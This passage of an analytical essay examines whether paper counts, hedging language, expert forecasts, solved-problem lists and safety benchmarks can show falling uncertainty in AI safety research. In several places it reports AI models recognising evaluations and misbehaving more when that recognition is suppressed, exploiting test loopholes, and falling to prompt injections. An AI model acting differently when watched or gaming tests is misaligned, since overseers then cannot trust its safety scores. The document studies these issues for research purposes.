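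A new product can create a false sign of agreement by changing what everyone writes about, as large language models did at ACL. Suppose a field used four terms equally often, and then the share of one of them, "language model", rose to 0.7 while the others fell to 0.1 each. The consensus score would rise from 0 to 0.32, although researchers had agreed only on what to study. Removing the term and recalculating would return the score to 0, because the other three terms are still equally common. Citations can mislead in a similar way. If everyone cites the paper that introduced a popular model, modularity may fall because that paper links groups that otherwise don't cite each other. An analyst could remove it, along with other papers cited mainly to identify the tools used, and see whether the divisions return.

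## Whether a literature shows uncertainty falling

Researchers can agree completely and still be very uncertain. Ten specialists might each give a lie detector a 50 per cent chance of working on much more capable AI models, and none of them could predict how a test would turn out. To learn whether a field has become less uncertain, an analyst needs to know what probability an informed person would give each possible answer, and how new evidence has changed those probabilities.

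### Uncertainty about a stated question

Entropy, which the previous section applied to vocabulary, can also measure how uncertain someone is about the answer to a question. The formula, −Σ p × log₂ p, is the same, but p is now the probability the person gives each answer. For a yes-or-no question, uncertainty is 1 bit when the person gives each answer 50 per cent, and 0 when the person is certain.

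Suppose a specialist gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and new evidence raises this to 80 per cent. Uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. If the specialist instead starts at 10 per cent and the evidence raises this to 40 per cent, uncertainty rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, because a claim that seemed unlikely now has close to a 50 per cent chance of being true.

Relative entropy measures how far the evidence moved the specialist's beliefs, whether towards certainty or away from it:

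information gained = Σ new p × log₂(new p / old p)

For the move from 10 to 40 per cent, this is 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.9), or about 0.45 bits. The move from 50 to 80 per cent gives only 0.28 bits. The evidence that raised uncertainty was therefore more informative. Good research can leave a field less certain than before, so a fall in uncertainty is not the only sign of learning.

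One surprising result can make a field less certain, but tests should reduce uncertainty on average. Suppose the claim is that the lie detector will fail on stronger models, and a test would raise an alarm 60 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. A specialist who gives the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true should expect an alarm 15 per cent of the time. An alarm would raise the probability of failure to 40 per cent, while a clean result would lower it to about 5 per cent and uncertainty to 0.27 bits. Averaged over both results, uncertainty falls from 0.47 bits to 0.38. If uncertainty rises on question after question, the earlier beliefs were probably overconfident or the questions have changed.

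### Disagreement, vagueness and tone

Uncertainty is easy to confuse with disagreement. Imagine a second group of ten specialists, five of whom give the detector a 1 per cent chance of working and five a 99 per cent chance. Their average is 50 per cent, the same as in the first group, although each of them is nearly certain. An analyst can separate the two cases:

uncertainty of the average belief = average uncertainty of the individuals + disagreement

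The left-hand side is 1 bit for both groups. In the first group, all of it comes from individual uncertainty, while in the second, 0.08 bits come from individual uncertainty and 0.92 from disagreement. The first group needs an experiment, but the second might first compare the evidence its members already have.

The question "Is AI safe?" is too vague for anyone to assign probabilities to its answers until someone defines which systems, which harms and how much risk would count. The list of answers also has to stay fixed for measurements of uncertainty to be comparable over time. If a detector is equally likely to work or fail, uncertainty is 1 bit. If researchers then discover that it could fail in two equally likely ways, and the analyst lists these separately, uncertainty rises to 1.5 bits even though the detector is still as likely to work.

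Tone is the easiest of these to measure but the least reliable. Following the linguist Ken Hyland, Thelwall (2026) separates three kinds of certainty in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* Epistemic certainty is how well the evidence supports a claim, linguistic certainty is how strongly the authors state it, and social certainty is how far other researchers accept it. Text analysis measures linguistic certainty directly, but a funder usually wants to know about epistemic certainty.

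### When uncertainty matters

Reducing uncertainty is most useful when it could change a decision. Suppose a company can rely on the lie detector alone and lose 100 units if it fails, or pay 20 units for human reviewers who would prevent the loss. The value of information is the amount by which a test would lower the company's expected loss. The table shows this value for a perfect test:

| Chance that the detector fails | Uncertainty (bits) | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
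|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The test is worth most at 20 per cent, where the company is undecided between the two options, even though uncertainty is highest at 50 per cent. At 80 per cent, uncertainty is the same as at 20 per cent but the test is worth only a quarter as much, because the company would almost certainly hire the reviewers anyway.

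The imperfect test described earlier also has value for a company that starts at 10 per cent. It lowers the expected loss from 10 to 7 units, and the whole benefit comes from the alarm, which leads the company to hire the reviewers. The alarm also raises uncertainty, so a funder who rewarded only reductions in uncertainty would count the test's most useful result as a failure.

### Estimating certainty from text

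The oldest method counts hedges, words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" that signal caution. According to *Towards medical knowmetrics*, hedges appear in about 11 per cent of the sentences in abstracts on PubMed, an index of medical research. Analysts often also count boosters, words such as "clearly" and "prove" that signal confidence.

Word lists can count a word that isn't a hedge in its context. *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles* illustrates this with "indicates", which is factual when an empty cell in a table indicates that the researchers did not use a query, but tentative when the absence of one protein indicates that cells need another. Word lists can also miss uncertainty expressed in other ways. For example, the statement that further research is necessary to understand whether a relationship is causal contains no word from the usual lists.

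That second example comes from Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*. They had trained annotators rate the certainty of findings from abstracts and news stories on a six-point scale. The number of hedges had a correlation of only 0.55 with these ratings, even though Pei and Jurgens had deliberately chosen many findings that contained hedges. They then trained several models to predict the ratings and tested them on findings set aside for the purpose:

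| What the model used | Correlation, full test set | Correlation, random sample of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words only | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| All words | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Hedging words alone were useless here, largely because few ordinary findings contain one. SciBERT did much better, but its correlation of 0.57 with the ratings explains only about a third of their variation. Some of the rest comes from disagreement among the annotators, whose agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.

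Pei and Jurgens also labelled six aspects of each finding, including its numbers, its probability and the conditions under which it holds. These labels may be more useful for safety research than an overall score, because a paper can report with certainty that an attack succeeded in 76 per cent of trials but express uncertainty about whether it would work on another model. SciBERT's average F1 score on the aspects was 0.66, and it was poor at recognising uncertainty about conditions, which was rare in the training data.

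They applied their best model to findings from 55,178 abstracts and found that papers by larger teams and papers in lower-impact journals stated findings with more certainty. Larger teams may have run bigger studies, or the people writing their abstracts may have been further from the experiments. In either case, a trend towards larger teams could make a literature sound more certain without any change in its findings on a particular question.

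A newer approach is to analyse claims that a language model has extracted from each paper. The extraction seems fairly reliable. In *SciZoom* (2026), Jang, Lee and Choi used a small language model to list the contributions of machine-learning papers that lacked a clear list of their own. Two annotators checked 223 of these contributions against the papers and, on average, rated 92 per cent fully supported and the rest partly supported.

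Interpreting the claims is harder. *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence* combined machine extraction with lists of hedges and boosters, and found that researchers who model how societies and the environment interact write about as confidently as physicists, though their predictions are probably less well supported than physicists' predictions.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both tasks in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. Their language model flagged 97 per cent of planted qualifications that had no basis in the source material, and wrongly flagged only 6 per cent of planted claims and genuine limitations. Another model judged whether authors' claims were justified, using a sheet of each paper's methods and results. Two doctoral students agreed with 9 of its 12 "supported" labels, but with none of its 12 "overstated" labels. The sample is small, but the results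 suggest that detecting how strongly authors state a claim is much easier than judging how strongly they should have stated it.

### Why tone can change when the evidence doesn't

The same result can sound more or less certain depending on where in the paper it appears. Thelwall had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in thousands of articles from eight journals on a scale from 1 to 10, separately for the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The claim was weakest in the discussion in six of the journals, the exceptions being the humanities and social science journals. An analyst who used full texts for older papers and abstracts for newer ones could therefore find rising certainty that came only from the change of source.

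Writing conventions change too. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…"*, studied 240 articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020, leaving out the abstracts:

| Discipline | Hedges per 10,000 words, 1960 | Hedges, 2020 | Boosters, 1960 | Boosters, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 143.8 | 88.1 | 68.7 | 43.9 |
| History | 132.6 | 84.3 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Mechanical engineering | 126.7 | 78.1 | 99.4 | 92.9 |
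| Physics | 117.9 | 70.6 | 89.9 | 84.0 |

Hedges fell by 37 to 40 per cent in every discipline over 60 years. Historians and physicists are unlikely to have resolved nearly the same share of their uncertainty in that time. A general move towards plainer, less personal writing is a better explanation, especially as boosters also fell. However, the sample is small, with 20 articles per discipline in each year, and some earlier studies that Yang and Guo cite found that hedging had increased in the sciences.

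Authors also have a reason to sound confident. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports that such language is also associated with more public attention. If researchers respond to this incentive, abstracts will become more assertive regardless of the experimental results.

AI-assisted editing is a further complication. Jang and colleagues compared abstracts at four machine-learning conferences before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedges fell by 23 per cent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the use of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed. An average abstract has 177 words, so this is a change from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Because hedges are so rare, counting them is of little use for judging any single paper.

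Jang and colleagues argue that changing norms would also have increased assertive language, so the pattern suggests that language models are removing cautious wording. But Yang and Guo's figures show hedges falling without a rise in boosters between 1960 and 1990, before these models existed. The comparison also doesn't adjust for topic, and the topics of machine-learning papers changed greatly after 2022. Language models may well have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't show how much.

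Experiments provide better evidence that editing can change tone. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which two language models received cautious paragraphs, the data behind them, and an instruction to make the text more polished and compelling for a leading journal. All 45 revisions made claims stronger than the data supported. The paragraphs were artificial, and asking for "compelling" text encourages exaggeration, so the rate in ordinary editing could be much lower.

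Newer models can instead add hedging. Liao and colleagues asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When the prompt said that the text should hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra softened 38 per cent of the claims and retracted another 8 per cent. In paragraphs that analysed results, it added 1.3 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. When asked only to polish the text, it added almost none. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 per cent of the claims under the peer-review prompt and retracted almost none.

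Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the changes against the full papers. Both considered 28 of GPT-6-astra's changes to claims justified and 10 unnecessary. Both also judged 36 of 60 qualifications that the models had added to be redundant. A program that counts hedges would not distinguish the useful corrections from the redundant qualifications.

AI reviewers gave paragraphs higher scores after models had revised them to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and lower scores after Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. If authors and reviewers both rely on models that prefer caution, the literature could begin to sound less certain in 2026, after years of sounding more certain, without a corresponding change in the evidence.

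An analyst can guard against some of these effects by comparing safety papers with other papers from the same conferences and years. If hedging fell by 23 per cent in both groups, the fall is not specific to safety research. The analyst can also have several language models rewrite the same abstracts, and then score every version. If the scores differ as much between versions as between years, editing alone could explain the yearly trend.

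### Comparing successive expert syntheses

Expert reviews of a whole body of evidence are a better source, because the reviewers have to say what the evidence supports and what is missing. When the same group publishes such reviews repeatedly, an analyst can check whether the gaps have closed.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) provides a precedent. It defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" as at least 90 and "extremely likely" as at least 95. The panel judged it likely in 2001, very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013 that people had caused most of the recent warming. At the minimum probabilities, uncertainty fell from 0.92 to 0.47 to 0.29 bits. The three statements aren't strictly comparable, because the first two concerned greenhouse gases and the third concerned human influence in general. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in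 *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, also found that people took the panel's words to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than it intended.

AI safety has no series as precise as this, but it does have two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The table compares the first edition (2025), from January 2025, with the second, by Bengio and colleagues, from February 2026:

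| Question | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI help people make biological weapons? | Some ability to give instructions; one company raised its risk rating from low to medium | Several companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices | More evidence of capability, but the role of practical barriers is still unclear |
| Will AI help cyberattackers more than defenders? | Unclear | Uncertain, although criminals and state-linked groups now use AI | Still open |
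| Could people lose control of AI? | Current systems lack the capabilities; experts disagree about the next several years | Current systems still lack them; too little evidence on how today's behaviour would scale | Still open, with more specific gaps |
| Do tests before release predict behaviour in use? | Reliable risk assessment is an open problem | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | The gap widened |
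| Has AI reduced employment? | Many economists expect new jobs to offset losses at least partly | No overall effect in American and Danish studies, but signs of decline for early-career workers | Partly closed for effects so far |

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so its statements about "current systems" describe the models of that time.

The clearest advances concern narrow questions. According to the first edition, AI systems could find some software vulnerabilities on their own but had needed human help to discover a previously unknown one in widely used software. By the second edition, an AI agent in one competition had identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. This left little doubt that AI could find such flaws, but the broader question of whether this helps attackers or defenders more was as open as before.

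Evidence on biological weapons developed differently. The report's *First Key Update* (October 2025) cited a study in which language models outperformed 94 per cent of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. It still called the evidence "limited and contested", because many studies lacked peer review or independent replication. As in the move from 10 to 40 per cent, a possibility that had seemed remote became harder to dismiss, so researchers had learned something but probably had less reason to be sure of the answer. Nobody can calculate the change in uncertainty, though, without stated probabilities.

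Evidence that models recognise tests is more troubling, because it also weakens older results. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good score is weaker evidence than developers had thought. Their uncertainty about that model should rise even if its score stays the same on every new test.

The *Second Key Update* (2025), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, reports that safeguards improved between the two editions. Developers reported fewer successful prompt injections (attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads). But attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, and evidence on how well safeguards work in real use was lacking. The number of companies with a published framework for managing severe risks more than doubled to at least 12, which shows more activity by companies but doesn't show that the frameworks reduce risk.

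The first edition also listed six questions on which researchers broadly agreed that advances would help:

- how fast AI capabilities will advance, and how to measure this
- which levels of risk should trigger safeguards
- how governments can get the information they need about AI systems
- how to assess risks reliably
- how AI models work internally
- how to design them to behave reliably

None of the six questions was settled a year later. The second edition said that progress could slow, continue or speed up, that models' inner workings were poorly understood and that companies had incentives to withhold information. It described partial advances on some of them, but a count of open questions would show no change.

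A different count could show a fall in uncertainty that never happened. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Any evidence gaps on those subjects disappeared from the text without anyone having closed them. An analyst therefore has to check whether a gap that disappears between editions was closed or its subject was dropped.

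The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that emerged from meetings of scientists, companies and officials in 2025 and 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) kept the three original areas of risk assessment, system development and control. It added a fourth, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also gave new prominence to models that recognise when they are being tested, openly released models close to the frontier, and the use of AI to supervise other AI.

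Some of these problems hardly arose with earlier systems. A company that has people check its models mainly needs to know whether the checks work. If it uses AI instead, it also needs to know whether the people in charge can understand and verify the AI's work. Changes in technology can therefore add to the list of open problems, even if researchers answer every question about last year's models.

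The 2026 Singapore Consensus also reports that several companies can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and that new models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. These points fit the trend in the *International AI Safety Report* but do not independently confirm it, because Yoshua Bengio helped lead both projects, they share several writers, and the consensus draws its research proposals partly from the report. The consensus is also meant to identify where research is needed, so it is unlikely to devote much space to questions that no longer need research.

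A more useful series would repeat the same precise questions in every edition and give a probability for each answer. For example, it could estimate the chance that a novice with a particular AI model could complete a defined laboratory task. When a new model appeared, the series would keep the old question and add another for the new model. Readers could then see whether uncertainty rose because of new evidence about the old model or because a new one had arrived.

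### Do publications measure only activity?

Some of the evidence above could support a sweeping conclusion, that publications can show only how much research people are doing. The argument has four premises:

1. Publication data record the amount of research.
2. More research can leave uncertainty lower, higher or unchanged.
3. More confident wording doesn't show that the evidence has become stronger.
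4. Publications contain nothing else that bears on uncertainty.

The first premise is true of paper counts, which measure only activity. Citations and mentions in policy documents are also evidence of influence, so "only activity" is too strong even for data that exclude the papers' content. But influence is weak evidence that uncertainty has fallen, since an influential paper can be wrong.

The second premise is correct, as the move from 10 to 40 per cent shows. But because informative research lowers uncertainty on average, a large rise in output can be evidence of a fall, though only weak evidence if output would probably have risen anyway. The count could have risen for reasons described earlier, such as larger conferences and newly popular chatbots, whether or not anyone was answering the main questions, so the rise should change an analyst's view of uncertainty very little.

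The third premise is mostly right, because genre, convention and editing can all change tone while the evidence stays the same. But careful authors do hedge more when their results are weaker, so tone could be informative in a comparison of papers on the same question, from the same period and in the same format, especially if their authors had not used AI to edit them. A trend across a whole field meets none of these conditions.

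The fourth premise is false. Papers also report methods and results, which can change what a reader should believe. Suppose an analyst who uses only publications gives the lie detector a 50 per cent chance of working on stronger models in general, then reads three papers reporting that it worked on three such models. If each success is twice as likely when the detector works in general as when it doesn't, and the tests are independent, the probability rises to 89 per cent and uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.50 bits.

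Shared methods and unpublished failures can make evidence look stronger than it is. If all three teams used the same flawed scoring program, for instance, their three successes may be no stronger evidence than one. The probability would then be 67 per cent and the uncertainty 0.92 bits.

The argument therefore holds against counts and mostly against measures of tone, but not against publications as a whole. A language model can help by finding the relevant experiments and extracting their results. Someone still has to judge how likely each result would have been if the claim were false, and they can't work that out from the number of papers or how confidently they are worded.

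## Checking publications against evidence outside them

To find out whether a count of papers measures progress, an analyst has to compare it with something other than papers. In software security, for example, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared databases of known software vulnerabilities with databases of the vulnerabilities that attackers have actually used. Known vulnerabilities have multiplied significantly faster than exploited ones, and discoveries of severe vulnerabilities have generally accelerated less than discoveries of minor ones. Someone who counted only discoveries could easily overestimate how much attacks had increased.

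When two quantities both rise over time, their correlation is weak evidence that one measures the other. The number of safety papers has risen so steeply since 2020 that it would correlate closely with almost anything else that grew in those years, including sales of AI chips. A stronger test would compare questions within the field to see whether researchers were more likely to have answered those with many papers than those with few. This requires a record of answers that doesn't depend on how many papers people write. Expert forecasts, lists of solved problems, benchmark scores and the judgement of research teams could each supply part of this record.

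### Expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a regularly surveyed panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify as AGI, a commercial AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. If most of the panel does come to agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

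The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that it does gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so a typical expert would not consider AGI more likely than not until about the late 2050s.

The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 describe a typical expert's own uncertainty. They don't show how much the experts disagree, because the institute took the median of everyone's answers for each date. With the individual forecasts, an analyst could separate the two, much as with entropy:

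total variance = average variance of each person's forecast + variance of people's mean forecasts

Suppose each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the experts' mean dates also have a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance of the combined forecast is 100 + 100 = 200. If the mean dates then converge to a standard deviation of 5 years while the standard deviation of each expert's forecast rises to 13.2 years, the total is still about 200. The combined forecast would look much the same, even though the experts agree more and each is less certain.

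Researchers disagree widely about when AI will be able to do all human work, and individual forecasters can be just as unsure. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The middle half of respondents' median dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to after 2120. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon, has given an 80 per cent range from 2027 to 2195.

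The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the same question twice, in mid-2025 and nine months later, which gives better evidence of change. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Overall, 15 per cent of participants raised their rating by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than one.

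The experts' best guesses converged somewhat, with the share who considered level 8 the most likely rising from 38 to 53 per cent. Their probabilities were still widely spread, averaging 35 per cent for level 8, 24 per cent for level 9, 11 per cent for level 10 and 30 per cent for all lower levels combined. With the lower levels counted as one answer, this distribution has an entropy of 1.9 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four answers. Part of this spread comes from disagreement between experts, but the averages don't show how much.

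Safety papers at the ten conferences increased eightfold between 2023 and 2025, but these forecasts show no sign of a comparable narrowing. The surveys asked different people different questions, so a modest narrowing could have gone undetected. Forecasts of AGI are also a poor test of safety research, most of which isn't about predicting when AGI will arrive.

Forecasts of harm are more relevant. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people alive within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

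| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Respondents also disagree more than these medians show. In the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent. In February 2026, 59 attendees at an event gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent loss of human power before 2100. These surveys define the outcome differently, so they can't show a trend over time, but they do suggest that the choice of respondents can affect the results more than the year does.

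Later rounds could be more informative if experts estimated risk separately for different rates of AI progress. An overall estimate of risk might fall only because experts expect slower progress. Better safety research would be a more plausible reason for a fall in the estimate that assumes rapid progress, although new laws could have the same effect. Written explanations from the panel would help to distinguish these two causes.

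Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 soon, but shorter-term forecasts give some idea of a panel's accuracy. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would be 80 per cent reliable on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, so most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year came within weeks.

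### Solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics has a much clearer record of which problems have been solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong contributor djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and checked which had been solved. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI was not just finding exceptions to false conjectures.

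This measure uses text only to decide which problems are prominent. It counts a problem as solved when someone has found a proof or a counterexample, regardless of how many papers followed. If the ranking is poor, the count will include less important problems, but they will still have been solved, and djbinder notes that a theorem stays proven.

Counting papers would give a very different picture of the results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 than counting solved problems. The release contained more than 700 papers on 372 problems, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent of the problems, or about 234, were fully solved and another 27 per cent were solved in special cases.

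Even in mathematics, counting solved problems depends on checking what each proof establishes and whether the result was already known. Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers' AI agents had produced valid proofs for problems that had been stated incorrectly. The site lists these separately, along with results that mathematicians already knew.

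A problem can also stay listed as open long after someone has solved it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from open to solved, but some of the solutions were years old (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A sudden rise in the number of problems listed as solved can therefore come partly from people finding solutions in old papers.

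The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results are a success rate of about 9 per cent, or about 6 per cent counting only complete solutions. The company didn't say which problems the model failed to solve. With a list fixed in advance by someone else, such as the 100 problems djbinder used, readers can see which ones remain unsolved.

Analysts also disagree about how to weight the problems. Weighting them by number of mentions favours famous problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems that mathematicians helped sort into tiers of significance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare pairs of problems and combines their choices into a ranking. Its October edition marks 243 of the 500 as open with some cases solved, so labelling each problem either "solved" or "unsolved"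 would misdescribe almost half the list.

Mathematicians may also gain little understanding when a question is settled. After OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter. An answer that nobody understands still reduces uncertainty about the original question, but it may help less with later ones.

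### What a list of safety questions would need

AI safety has no comparable list, partly because many of its questions are not precise enough to settle. An analyst who wanted to build one would have to adapt each feature that makes the mathematical count work:

| Feature | Mathematics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | A formal statement | Named models, a defined behaviour and a threshold for success |
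| Way to settle it | A proof or counterexample | A test that outsiders design in advance and run themselves |
| Partial answers | Special cases | Results for some models, attacks or uses |
| Importance | Mentions, experts' views or model comparisons | The same, plus how much harm a wrong answer could cause |
| Permanence | A theorem stays proven | A new model may need a new entry |

One entry could be based on the lie detector from the earlier example: does a detector trained only on model A catch at least 90 per cent of the lies that model B tells in a hidden set of conversations, while wrongly flagging no more than 1 per cent of its honest answers? An outside team would keep the conversations and publish the result, whatever it was. The team would still need evidence that the model internally represents a false answer as false before labelling it a lie, and researchers may disagree about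 what counts as evidence.

Many safety questions are also easier to answer one way than the other. For example, a single successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but failed attempts can't prove that it never will. If a safeguard survives 300 independent attacks of the same kind, such attacks could still succeed about 1 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and a more inventive attacker might do much better. A count of settled questions would therefore include more failures than successes, even if safeguards were improving. The list could partly correct for this by including questions about how often a safeguard fails under stated conditions, instead of whether it can fail at all.

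### Benchmarks that measured capability

Benchmarks already provide tests with exact scores, and a rising score on a safety benchmark might seem to be the outside evidence that paper counts lack. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed why it may not be. They asked whether models scored better on safety benchmarks mainly because the models had become more capable. Their method had three steps:

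1. Collect many models' scores on benchmarks of general ability, such as knowledge and reasoning.
2. Combine these into one capability score for each model, using the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.
3. Calculate the correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on a safety benchmark.

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If no two models tie, the formula is:

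correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on safety. Then Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, so the safety benchmark adds little information beyond the capability ranking. If the safety ranks were 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, Σd² would be 14 and the correlation would be 0.3.

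Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' capability. These benchmarks included tests of ethical knowledge, a popular test of truthfulness and tests of how well people liked a chatbot's replies. Scores on tests of bias, resistance to jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, tracked capability much less closely. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models were less safe because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon. A developer could therefore present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

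Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the choice of measure affects the result. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. It improves when a model gets more answers right, so it tracked capability closely. A second measure, which compares stated confidence with the share of correct answers at that confidence, depended much less on capability. Two papers could therefore both report "better calibration" when only one had found an improvement that larger models wouldn't have brought anyway.

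A safety improvement can be real even if benchmark scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models give fewer false medical answers, patients are safer whatever the cause. The correlation is evidence about whether safety research produced the improvement, but it can't fully answer that question, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. The method would then attribute some of the effect of that training to capability. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, since scores assigned at random would also be independent of capability.

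An analyst could instead look at the part of a safety score that capability doesn't predict. If models of a given capability usually score 70 and one scores 82, the analyst would try to explain the extra 12 points. An experiment that gave the same model two kinds of safety training would be better still, since capability would be nearly the same in both versions.

Models' ability to recognise tests, noted earlier, is another reason to doubt good scores. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses Anthropic's research on this ability in Claude Sonnet 4.5. During tests for misaligned behaviour, the model often said that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. If more capable models are better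 at spotting tests, safety scores could rise with capability even if behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same. The 2024 method would detect the correlation between capability and safety scores, but not this reason for it.

### The case of interpretability

Interpretability accounts for about a third of the conference papers on safety, more than any other subject, so paper counts should be most informative here. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers' hopes for the subject rose and fell. They first looked, without success, for single neurons that each represented one concept. In 2023 they found that combinations of neurons often did correspond to concepts, and funders put tens of millions of dollars into the field.

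By 2024 and 2025, the method looked much less promising. Techniques that had worked on very simple models failed on real ones, and different teams produced different maps of the same model. A combination of neurons that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection. On practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods. The number of conference papers on interpretability kept growing while many specialists were losing confidence in the main technique.

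Opinion shifted again in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that earlier researchers had misread the evidence and that neurons are far easier to interpret than they had believed. *I Can See Everything* quotes his estimate that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) in one model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. Some commentators at OpenAI compared the work to the great moments of deep learning, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely good. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes the work as grounds for optimism but the subject as very far from solved.

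The percentage of neurons that researchers understand comes closer to measuring progress than the number of papers does, but it depends on what counts as understanding. Researchers could know the main function of 90 per cent of a network's neurons without knowing how they work together to produce a decision. *I Can See Everything* also warns against comparing the 90 per cent figure with an older one of 1.7 per cent, because researchers obtained the two in different ways.

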